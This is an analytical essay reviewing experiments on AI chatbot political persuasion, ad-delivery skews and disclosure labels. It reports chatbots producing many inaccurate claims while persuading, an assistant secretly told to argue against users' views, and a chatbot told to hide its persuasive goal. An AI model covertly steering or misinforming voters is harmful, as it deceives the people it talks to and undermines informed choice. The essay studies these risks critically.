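The experiment with 76,977 people that found a gain of 0.43 points from tailoring also tested conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paid British adults to talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes.

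Other participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.60 points more. The researchers report the gain from conversation as 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

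Conversation added seven or eight times as much as tailoring did. The researchers tried several kinds of tailoring, including telling the model what a participant thought and why, and training it on people's profiles. None of them added more than a point.

The gain from conversation may come partly from adapting to what people write and partly from containing more text than a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation in their two experiments, but those experiments were much smaller.

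Several other choices mattered more than tailoring. Two releases of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed in persuasiveness by about 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. When the researchers gave a small, freely available model extra training in persuasion, it became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o release.

### More claims, and more false ones

Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some canvassers do, were less persuasive than the plain one. Across the different instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

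Hackenburg and colleagues then had an AI system with web search rate 466,769 of these claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But only 62 per cent of the claims by the more persuasive release of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The researchers also estimated that a campaign combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training could move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested. Each conversation would contain 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent, which would raise the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to nearly seven.

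The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. One training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. So a campaign could probably correct its bot's errors without losing votes, but it would have to pay for the checking.

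Accuracy may also depend on which side a chatbot takes. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and a related one, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that chatbots' facts were especially unreliable when the chatbots supported right-wing positions.

### Chatbots against advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) compared seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with campaign advertisements, in a study of 19,145 people. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower, in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5.

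On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, but because of a technical fault, people who should have seen the advertisement saw a blank page. The researchers substituted a result from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the advertisement. The immigration result is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the advertisement. Even there, the chatbots won more people over but also took up more of their time, typically writing about 600 words, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most.

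In the study's second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Chen, Kalla and Le also borrowed the instruction to use facts, but this time it brought no overall gain. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but conversations that urged people to do something, such as call a representative, were more persuasive. The causation may run the other way, since a chatbot might suggest a phone call only to someone who already seems to agree. What makes a chatbot persuasive is therefore less settled than the first study suggested.

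### Chatbots against skilled people

Language models have been able to match professionals at writing single messages for some time. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's messages on three divisive American issues moved readers two to three points further than messages by political consultants. Having GPT-4 imitate the reader's own party did not significantly increase the effect overall.

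In a harder test, using live argument, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with people who had strong reasons to win, including prizes of up to £1,000 (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, and how much further the AI models moved it.

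| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Many of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind.

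The AI's lead came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The rules may also have slowed the debaters, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

This matters for campaign bots because text messages are usually short. In Sehgal and colleagues' vaccine trial, too, the chatbot that wrote short, informal messages did worse than the one that wrote in its usual style. A texting bot may therefore be only about as persuasive as an elite debater, but that would be enough for a campaign that could never hire a thousand debaters.

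The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity, though in this study they had to type.

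Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

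In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked whether chatbots are cheaper than advertising once a campaign has paid to get people's attention. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the version later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* estimates the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

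The calculation divides the price of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person. Campaign professionals told the researchers that 1,000 showings of an unskippable YouTube advertisement cost about $50 in 2024, or 5 cents each. In their experiment, a video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. Because participants had to watch and were told to pay attention, the researchers assumed that a real advertisement would keep only 1 per cent of that effect, or 0.05 points. That is a 0.0005 chance of persuading each viewer, and dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives $100 per person persuaded.

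The researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for running the model. With an effect of 5 percentage points, that is $74 per persuaded voter. The cost per persuaded voter fell to $53 when they offered people a dollar to talk, and to $48 when they recruited participants from Prolific, a paid-survey website.

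The comparison depends almost entirely on the assumption by Chen and his colleagues that, in real life, the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect but the advertisement would keep only 1 per cent. They had asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life, and 1 per cent was the lowest answer. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of advertising from $100 to about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per voter.

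Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, which are reasonable if the aim is to avoid underestimating the threat. But the figures are poor evidence that chatbots are more cost-effective.

They judged traditional methods easier to scale because people must agree to talk to a chatbot but not to see an unskippable advertisement. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, only 73 (about 0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes, even at the lowest estimate of its effect.

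The researchers' calculation for Meta looks better for the chatbot, at 57,000 votes, but the campaign would have to show its offer to 130 million people, about half of all American adults. They also warn that a campaign might get fewer replies than they did, because people respond more readily to universities.

### What a million texts could achieve

A campaign with a list of phone numbers avoids the cost of advertising for conversations, but it still needs replies. Suppose it sends a million texts, 1 per cent of them lead to a conversation, and 3 in every 100 people who talk to the bot change their minds:

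1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 300.

The reply rate is close to the one in Wisconsin. The 3-point effect is an assumption, though *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Conversations | Changed minds |
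|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 300 |
| 5 per cent reply | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| One reply in five becomes a real conversation | 2,000 | 60 |
| The effect is 13 points | 10,000 | 1,300 |
| Only 14 per cent of the effect lasts | 10,000 | 42 |
| Tailoring adds 0.43 points | 10,000 | 343 |

Javaid reported a range of reply rates for texting bots, with 5 per cent at the low end. The AI achieved an effect of about 13 points against the debaters and canvassers, and 14 per cent of that effect remained five to ten months later.

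In this example, tailoring persuades 43 more people, while doubling the reply rate from 1 to 2 per cent would persuade 300 more. A campaign should therefore work on getting replies before improving its profiles. The opening text may matter even more, because everybody on the list receives it. If it moved opinion by 0.05 points, the effect Chen and his colleagues assumed for an advertisement, it would change 500 minds even if nobody replied.

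All these totals are probably too high. Many experiments measure opinion on a 0-to-100 scale, where an average rise of 3 points can mean that everyone warmed slightly to a policy without anyone changing sides. The people who reply to a campaign's text may also already support the campaign.

### Why paid participants overstate reach

A campaign's hardest problem is getting people to talk to its chatbot, and researchers solve it by paying them. Their participants have set time aside, expect to discuss whatever comes up, and usually give their opinion again as soon as the conversation ends. Chen and his colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people who came from a Meta advertisement.

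In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary assistant for those eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

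The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, eight weeks of covert persuasion had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to everyday talk about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the people with the covert version had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everybody's home screen, yet 40 per cent still never encountered it.

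People rarely encountered the covert assistant's argument about basic income, but that only partly explains its weaker effect. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert assistant typically devoted about 54 words to basic income in a conversation on something else, compared with 212 in the open one. Some people still noticed, and users of the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

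Velez and colleagues used the covert assistant to test the fear that the company behind a popular chatbot could quietly steer its users. A campaign's bot differs because it texts people openly about an election. Still, the gap between 1 and 21 points shows how much an experiment's result can depend on researchers arranging the conversation.

The assistant also had a good deal of personal information. The researchers had asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot, and the assistant had talked with everyone for four weeks before the persuasion began. This information did not make up for the lack of a sustained argument. But every group's assistant had it, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

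Few people discuss elections with chatbots so far. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. That share may grow, which would give companies more chances to persuade people who never replied to a campaign's text.

### Accuracy and access

A campaign's bot would persuade almost as well without personal profiles, so rules that protect only personal data would leave most of its power to persuade in place.

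They would also leave the false claims in place. At the rate estimated for the most persuasive combination, 10,000 conversations would contain about 67,000 inaccurate claims. Everyone who talked to the bot would read some of them, including the large majority who did not change their minds. Ruth might keep her opinion of the candidate but believe the wrong date for the hospital's closure.

Voters do not reliably notice false claims. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The duty to check claims therefore falls on the campaign and on the company that makes the model.

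A defender of these bots can reply that ordinary campaigning is often misleading too. Some of the AI models in those contests were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Replacing a dishonest leaflet with a well-checked bot would leave voters better informed. Such a bot is possible, but a campaign judged only by votes has little reason to pay for one.

The other concern is who can use the best models. Suppose two rival campaigns each hold 10,000 conversations, one with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other with Grok 4. If the effects in the 2026 experiment carried over in full, which is unlikely, the first campaign would persuade 690 more people than the second, while tailoring would add only about 43.

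Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways this could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments might get the strongest systems, or the companies that build them might decide which positions their models will argue for. The second could happen even if every campaign had equal access. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity or local group compete with a rival that can afford professionals. Access may spread, since a small model caught up with GPT-4o after extra training, but people who ignore the large companies' safeguards would gain access too.

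Although a bot that knows nothing about Ruth can persuade her almost as well as one that has her anxiety score, the campaign still needs personal data to choose whom to text.

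## Do different groups get equal treatment?

Once a campaign has chosen whom to contact, automated systems can still treat those people differently without anyone asking for it. An advertising platform determines who on the list sees the message and what each showing costs. A language model given a reader's sex may change its tone as well as its argument. These differences are harder to question than a campaign manager's decision to skip some voters, because the manager can be asked to explain it.

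### The price of reaching the other side

In tests that cost about $13,700 in Facebook advertising, Ali and colleagues found that an advertisement's content alone can change which party's voters see it. In their test on North Carolina voters, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans, they ran three advertisements side by side. Democrats made up 69 per cent of the people who saw an advertisement for Bernie Sanders, 39 per cent of those who saw one for Donald Trump, and 47 per cent of those who saw a neutral one encouraging people to vote.

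Facebook also charged different prices to show the advertisements. Among users it had classed as conservative, 1,000 showings cost $15.39 for a Sanders advertisement, $12.65 for a neutral one and $10.98 for a Trump one. Among liberal users, the Trump advertisement cost more than the Sanders one.

Users might have caused the price difference by ignoring candidates they disliked. To check, the researchers ran advertisements that looked identical to users, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked went to a government page about registering, but when Facebook's software inspected the link, it found a copy of Sanders's or Trump's website. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost up to 1.5 times as much when the software saw Sanders's site instead of Trump's. Part of the price difference therefore came from Facebook's prediction about the content, before users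 had reacted to it.

Ali and colleagues found no significant skew between the audiences when they targeted people who had donated to the candidates, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about those people to predict their interest. Skews also tended to be smaller with larger audiences. The researchers could test only their own advertisements, most of them on small budgets, and Facebook's system has changed since 2019. Small budgets are common, though. In one analysis they cite, 82 per cent of political advertisements on Facebook cost less than $100.

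Facebook charges each candidate more to reach the other's supporters, which it could defend as even-handed because both candidates pay extra and users see more of what interests them. American broadcasters follow a stricter standard, dating from 1927, which requires them to offer airtime to all candidates for the same office on equivalent terms. By that standard, Sanders and Trump should pay the same to reach the same conservative. The stricter standard seems better for elections, because Facebook's pricing makes persuading opponents more expensive than rousing supporters, so voters hear less from the side they might have been willing to consider.

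### German parties and their audiences

Ali and colleagues ran an experiment, so they could isolate the platform's part in the skew. Studies of real campaigns cover far more advertisements, but they make it harder to separate the platform's choices from the parties'.

Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, examined 81,549 advertisements from the six main parties in Germany's 2021 election. They compared the ages and genders each party targeted with those of the people who saw its advertisements. The far-right AfD reached about 13 per cent more men than it targeted, while the Greens reached 5 per cent more women and 8 per cent fewer men. Every party except the AfD also reached a younger audience than it targeted.

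The parties' advertisements appeared about 127 times per euro on average, but the AfD's appeared 203 times, the liberal FDP's 182 and the Greens' only 36. This doesn't show that the system favoured the AfD, because the parties wanted different audiences. Green voters, for example, have above-average incomes and may cost more to reach.

To allow for such differences, the researchers trained a model to predict each advertisement's showings per euro from its targeting, timing, tone and other features. Relative to the average advertisement, the FDP got 10 per cent more than predicted and the AfD only 2 per cent more. The study's summary describes a bias towards populist parties, but on this measure the FDP, which is not populist, had the larger advantage. The model's inputs included the party's name, so its predictions may already include part of any advantage a party had. The model also explained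 only about 40 per cent of the variation between advertisements. The study is good evidence that audiences differed from the ones parties asked for, but weak evidence about which party gained.

### Men and women in the 2024 European elections

A newer audit by some of the same researchers, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 25 countries in the three months before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Among advertisements that parties had not aimed at either gender, men accounted for 54.1 per cent of views overall. The imbalance was larger for populist parties, even after the researchers allowed for country, age targeting, timing, tone and images.

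The researchers subtracted women's share of the audience from men's and found that this gap was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties. Each point that moves from women to men widens the gap by two, so men's share was only about 3.1 points higher. If men make up 54 per cent of the audience for an ordinary party's advertisement, they would make up about 57 per cent for a similar one from a populist party. The paper's summary nonetheless gives the difference in men's share as 6 points. An appendix repeats the analysis with men's share as the outcome. There, the figure for far-right parties halves from 7.0 to 3.5, as it should, but the figure for populist parties stays at 6.2, which looks like a mistake.

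Far-left parties had the opposite skew, with a gap 7.4 points lower than that of centrist parties. In Sweden, before any adjustment, men made up 71 per cent of the far-right audience and women made up 56 per cent of the far-left audience.

Meta's delivery system is a plausible cause. If men click more on far-right advertisements, the system shows them more of these advertisements, which produces more clicks from men and strengthens the prediction that they will click. But the researchers could see only which ages and genders parties had targeted, not which interests or detailed locations. If a party had targeted people interested in football, that choice would have led to more men seeing its advertisement, but the researchers would still have counted it as open to both genders. Bär and colleagues accept that their data can't establish a cause. Nobody can now repeat the study with new elections,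 because Meta has stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU.

When women see fewer far-right advertisements than men, they have less chance to object to them, even though they also vote on the parties' proposals. Opponents of those parties might welcome this disparity, but they would also have to accept that the same system shows men fewer advertisements from the far left.

### When a health survey reaches the wrong people

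Charities and public bodies have less reason than political parties to want a lopsided audience, but they may get one anyway. *Is the Facebook Ad Algorithm a Climate Discourse Influencer?*, by Sankaranarayanan, Hemberg and colleagues, reports an experiment in which Facebook favoured certain places and demographic groups when it delivered climate advertisements, partly because of the pictures used. A climate group that chose a photograph of a power station for its looks could change who sees its advertisement without knowing it.

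Researchers who recruit people for surveys notice such skews because they can see who responds. In 2020, a survey about COVID-19 drew too many white women and too few men and members of ethnic minorities, according to *Social media as a recruitment platform for a nationwide online survey*. The researchers suspected that Facebook's system had classified the advertisement as more suitable for women, though they couldn't confirm it. They added an advertisement aimed only at men, which raised both the number of men who answered and their share of respondents.

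Price explains the skew more clearly in *Sampling Sexual and Gender Minority Youth With UnACoRN*, which reports on a survey advertised to people aged 15 to 29. Clicks from under-18s cost 21 cents, against 29 cents for everyone else, so Meta moved more of the budget to the younger group. Under-18s made up 61 per cent of visitors. These researchers also responded by running separate advertisements, in this case for adults.

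Giving each group its own budget gives the platform less control over which groups see an ad. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested this in a real campaign that advertised help for small-business owners. Splitting the budget reduced the skew while limiting the extra cost, and the researchers found a way to include users whose demographic group was unknown.

Equal delivery does cost something. Suppose the bus campaign has $3,000, and 1,000 showings cost $10 for younger voters and $20 for older ones.

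| How the campaign divides $3,000 | Showings to younger voters | Showings to older voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest showings only | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Equal money for each group | 150,000 | 75,000 | 225,000 |
| Equal showings for each group | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If a campaign spends the same amount on each group, older voters still get half as many showings. Giving each group the same number of showings reduces the campaign's total to a third below its maximum. A council explaining a new tax should probably accept that loss, since everyone will pay the tax. A party has more freedom to spend its money where it buys the most showings.

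The remedy also depends on tools that critics of targeting want to remove. An advertiser can set aside money for men or older people only if the platform lets it select them. A ban on targeting by gender or age would stop a campaign from deliberately excluding women, but also stop a health department from correcting an audience with too few men.

### How language models write for men and women

A campaign that texts everybody on its list avoids the auction, but the texts may differ in ways the campaign did not request. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 by having each write messages of about 50 words that encouraged Americans to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The instructions named the reader's gender, one of four age groups, one of five regions and one of 11 themes, such as patriotism or human health. Each model wrote one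 message for every combination, which made 440 per model and 1,320 in total.

Some words appeared much more often in messages for one gender. GPT-4o used "trailblazer", "innovator" and "adventure" disproportionately for men, and "comfort", "home" and "tradition" for women. Islam measured this with an odds ratio, which compares how large a share of the counted words a particular word makes up in each set of messages. The paper illustrates it with an invented case in which "driven" is 25 of 500 adjectives for men and 10 of 600 for women. After adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio is

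(26 ÷ 476) ÷ (11 ÷ 591) = 2.93.

Islam gives 2.47 by mistake, but the error affects only the example. Some of the words that differed most are also uninformative. "Man", "guy" and "lady" appear on the lists mainly because the models were addressing men or women.

To measure how forceful the messages were, Islam built a "persuasion bias index":

index = (H − L) ÷ (H + L) + (C − D) ÷ (C + D) + 0.1 × N.

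H and L are the numbers of verbs that suggest high and low agency (control over events), respectively. C and D are the numbers of words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", and of hedges, such as "might" and "could". N is the number of imperatives. Either fraction is set to zero if the message has none of the words it is based on.

One message that Mistral wrote for older women contains three imperatives (to save money, make a difference and ask about solar power) and the sentence "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you." It scores 1 for agency because it has a high-agency word and no low-agency ones, and 1 for certainty because it has "will" and no hedges. The imperatives add 0.3, for a total of 2.3. A message with only low-agency verbs, only hedges and two imperatives would score −1.8.

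Messages for men scored higher on average with all three models, although the difference for Mistral was not statistically significant. The last three columns show how much each part of the index contributed to the gap.

| Model | Men | Women | Gap | Agency | Certainty | Imperatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.119 | −0.006 | 0.125 | −0.009 | 0.141 | −0.007 |
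| Mistral-Large-2.1 | 0.229 | 0.165 | 0.063 | −0.039 | 0.123 | −0.020 |

These contributions need a small correction to the averages that Islam reports, which do not add up to the index. For GPT-4o's messages to men, the printed averages for the three parts add up to 0.76, but the index is 0.56. According to an appendix, the average for agency leaves out messages that contained none of the listed verbs, while the index counts them as zero. Only 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages had such a verb, and only 70 of Llama's. If the messages without one are also counted as zero in the average, the sums match the index.

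Only certainty differed consistently between messages for women and men. The difference was significant for all three models and accounts for more than all of Llama's gap. It is modest, roughly equivalent to one in eight messages for women having hedges and no words of certainty while the matching messages for men had neither.

Even that may overstate how tentative the women's messages were, because Islam counts "can" as a hedge. One of the lowest-scoring messages, which few readers would find hesitant, urges women in the Southeast to lead the nation in clean energy and adds that "together, we can power our homes and careers". The agency score can also misclassify words that can be nouns or verbs. In the message about grandkids, the word counted as a high-agency verb is "changes", but it is a noun there, referring to changes that readers have seen.

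The results for age are less consistent. GPT-4o and Llama wrote their highest-scoring messages for people aged 45 to 64, while Mistral's were for people over 65. Islam writes in the summary that messages for younger people tended to be more assertive, but Llama's messages for those aged 18 to 24 had the lowest average of its four age groups. Islam also concludes that adding a region and theme makes the disparities larger, but nobody can check this for the index, because Islam did not calculate the index for the 48 messages written without that context.

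The index measures wording, and no readers took part, so a higher score does not mean that a message persuades more people. A hedged message can also be more honest, in which case the men got the worse message. For example, "Solar panels could cut your bills" may be true of a house where "solar panels will cut your bills" is false.

All three models are now old, so the audit is a poor guide to how current ones write. It also covers only American messages about energy, treats gender as male or female, and does not vary race, religion or language. The election chatbots that Greene tested were less accurate in Spanish than in English. Differences between languages may matter more than differences in tone, because a wrong polling date harms a voter more than timid wording does.

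### Fair differences and stereotypes

Tailoring means treating people differently, so a difference between two messages does not by itself make them unfair. Their fairness depends on what the difference is based on.

A council that writes about heating grants only to people over 70 is following the grant's eligibility rule. The bot that told the 67-year-old man which bus stopped at the hospital was responding to something he had said about his wife. Both messages relied on a known, relevant fact about the recipient. The climate group that sent a message for mothers to a woman without children had only guessed that she was a mother.

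A guess about a voter may be unfair even if the generalisation behind it is true, though campaigners might disagree. Suppose 30 per cent of voters over 60 in the bus campaign's county travel to hospital by bus, compared with 10 per cent of younger voters. Older voters are then three times as likely to need the route, but a message about the hospital would still not apply to 70 per cent of them, and younger people on regular treatment would receive only messages about commuting.

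How much this matters depends on the harm a wrong guess does. The campaign does little harm if the younger patient's message opens with commuting and mentions the hospital stop further down, but if it leaves the stop out, the patient may vote without knowing about the one thing in the plan that would help. Guesses about weakness or role deserve more suspicion than guesses about bus routes, because people may reasonably resent them even when they are correct. For example, a grandmother who runs a business may not want every letter about energy to mention her grandchildren, even if she loves them.

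Language models make stereotyping in political messages more uniform. Canvassers stereotype voters too, but their stereotypes vary, so a voter who meets several canvassers encounters different ones. If many campaigns use the same few models, and a model tends to write about home for women and adventure for men, voters will get the same assumptions from many campaigns. No campaign would have chosen this uniformity, and each might find its own messages harmless.

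### Equal wording, equal information or equal respect

The simplest standard is to give everyone the same text. Anyone can check this by comparing two copies, and it rules out stereotypes about individual readers. But it would also forbid the council from translating a leaflet or reading it aloud to someone who cannot read. It also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since Facebook delivered Ali and colleagues' disguised advertisements to different people at different prices even though the wording was exactly the same.

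Equal information requires less uniformity, since each version may start with a different reason and use different examples as long as every reader can learn the same important facts. For the bus tax, these would include what it costs a household, which routes it pays for and when the vote is. A candidate would have to give the villager and the environmentalist the same position on the wind farm. This standard allows most of what supporters value in tailoring, and a campaign can check whether it meets the standard by listing the facts and searching each version for them. A short text may have to link to the full plan for some of the facts, which is a weaker kind of equality because few people will follow the link.

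Two messages can contain the same facts and still treat their readers differently. One might give a man the figures and let him decide, while the other gives a woman the same figures and reassures her that she need not worry about the details. Equal respect would rule out the second message, because it treats her as less able to judge. This standard comes closest to what troubles people about stereotypes, but it is the hardest to apply. Readers disagree about what is patronising, and counting verbs will not settle the disagreement. Islam's index gives higher scores to messages that use commands and express certainty, which are not especially respectful ways to address people.

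Equal information is the best minimum for campaigns and public bodies, because outsiders can test it and it protects people from the most serious loss. Equal wording makes sense for the few things that have no reason to vary, such as the date of an election or the documents a voter must bring. Equal respect has to be judged, preferably by people from the groups who will receive the messages. None of these standards covers someone who never sees the message, so a public body also needs to check who its advertisements reached.

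A language model makes part of this checking easy. Before texting Ruth, the hospital campaign can have the model write the same message for a man of her age at her address, and compare the two. The campaign could repeat this for a thousand voters in an afternoon, which would be impossible with human canvassers. If the man's version includes how many minutes the closure would add to an ambulance journey, and Ruth's includes only that the candidate cares about families, the campaign should rewrite hers.

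## Can disclosure protect the people targeted?

The hospital campaign can compare the text it sent Ruth with the version it sent a man, but Ruth has only her own and the opposing candidate has neither. Disclosure would give them some of what the campaign knows. Some people who favour disclosure hope a notice will make Ruth read the text more critically. Others want journalists and opponents to be able to check the campaign. Still others think she has a right to know that a machine wrote to her and why the campaign chose her, whatever she does with that knowledge.

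A measure can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. A label may give Ruth information she is entitled to without changing how she reads the text, and a public database can help a journalist even if no voter opens it.

### Pop-up warnings on tailored advertisements

Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning makes tailored advertisements less persuasive. They chose people with especially high or low scores for openness to experience and showed each of them 15 real political advertisements from British Facebook, without pictures or sponsors' names. Ten of the advertisements suited the person's level of openness and five did not. Five of the ten that suited it came with a pop-up that stayed on the screen until the person closed it. In the second and third studies, the pop-up warned that the advertisement seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". The table shows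 the average ratings of persuasiveness on a five-point scale.

| Study | People | Did not suit the reader | Suited the reader, with warning | Suited the reader, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The researchers estimated that suitable advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than unsuitable ones, and that the warning reduced their scores by only 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third. Only the third study's reduction was statistically significant, and barely (P = 0.046).

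The warning clearly did not remove the advantage of tailoring. Carrella and colleagues also conclude that the warning had practically no effect, because the effect stayed within 0.126 points of zero. That margin is wide: in every study, it is more than half of tailoring's advantage. In the third study, the warning's estimated effect was over a third of that advantage, so a modest benefit is still possible.

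The warning may have been weak because it gave people no reason to doubt the advertisement. Some may have taken it as a recommendation. The researchers also told participants that the matching relied on their answers to earlier surveys, which probably seemed fairer than a guess based on their browsing. The studies measured ratings, so they can't show whether the warning affected anyone's opinion of a policy.

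### Labelling the machine or revealing its purpose

A label saying that AI wrote a message seems to do no better. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, which could easily be chance, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some distrust of machines.

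Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot acting on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that goal. It moved opinion by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

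The AI label gave people little new information, because 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. It is less obvious why the instructions made such a difference, since participants already knew that a campaign was behind the conversation. Perhaps the order to hide the goal alerted them. The experiment can't separate the effect of that order from the effect of the rest of the notice, so the same kind of notice might have less effect if a campaign's chatbot had no such order.

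A general warning can also protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that operators can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. This warning reduced the chatbot's effect on their opinions by about half, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 per cent. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance.

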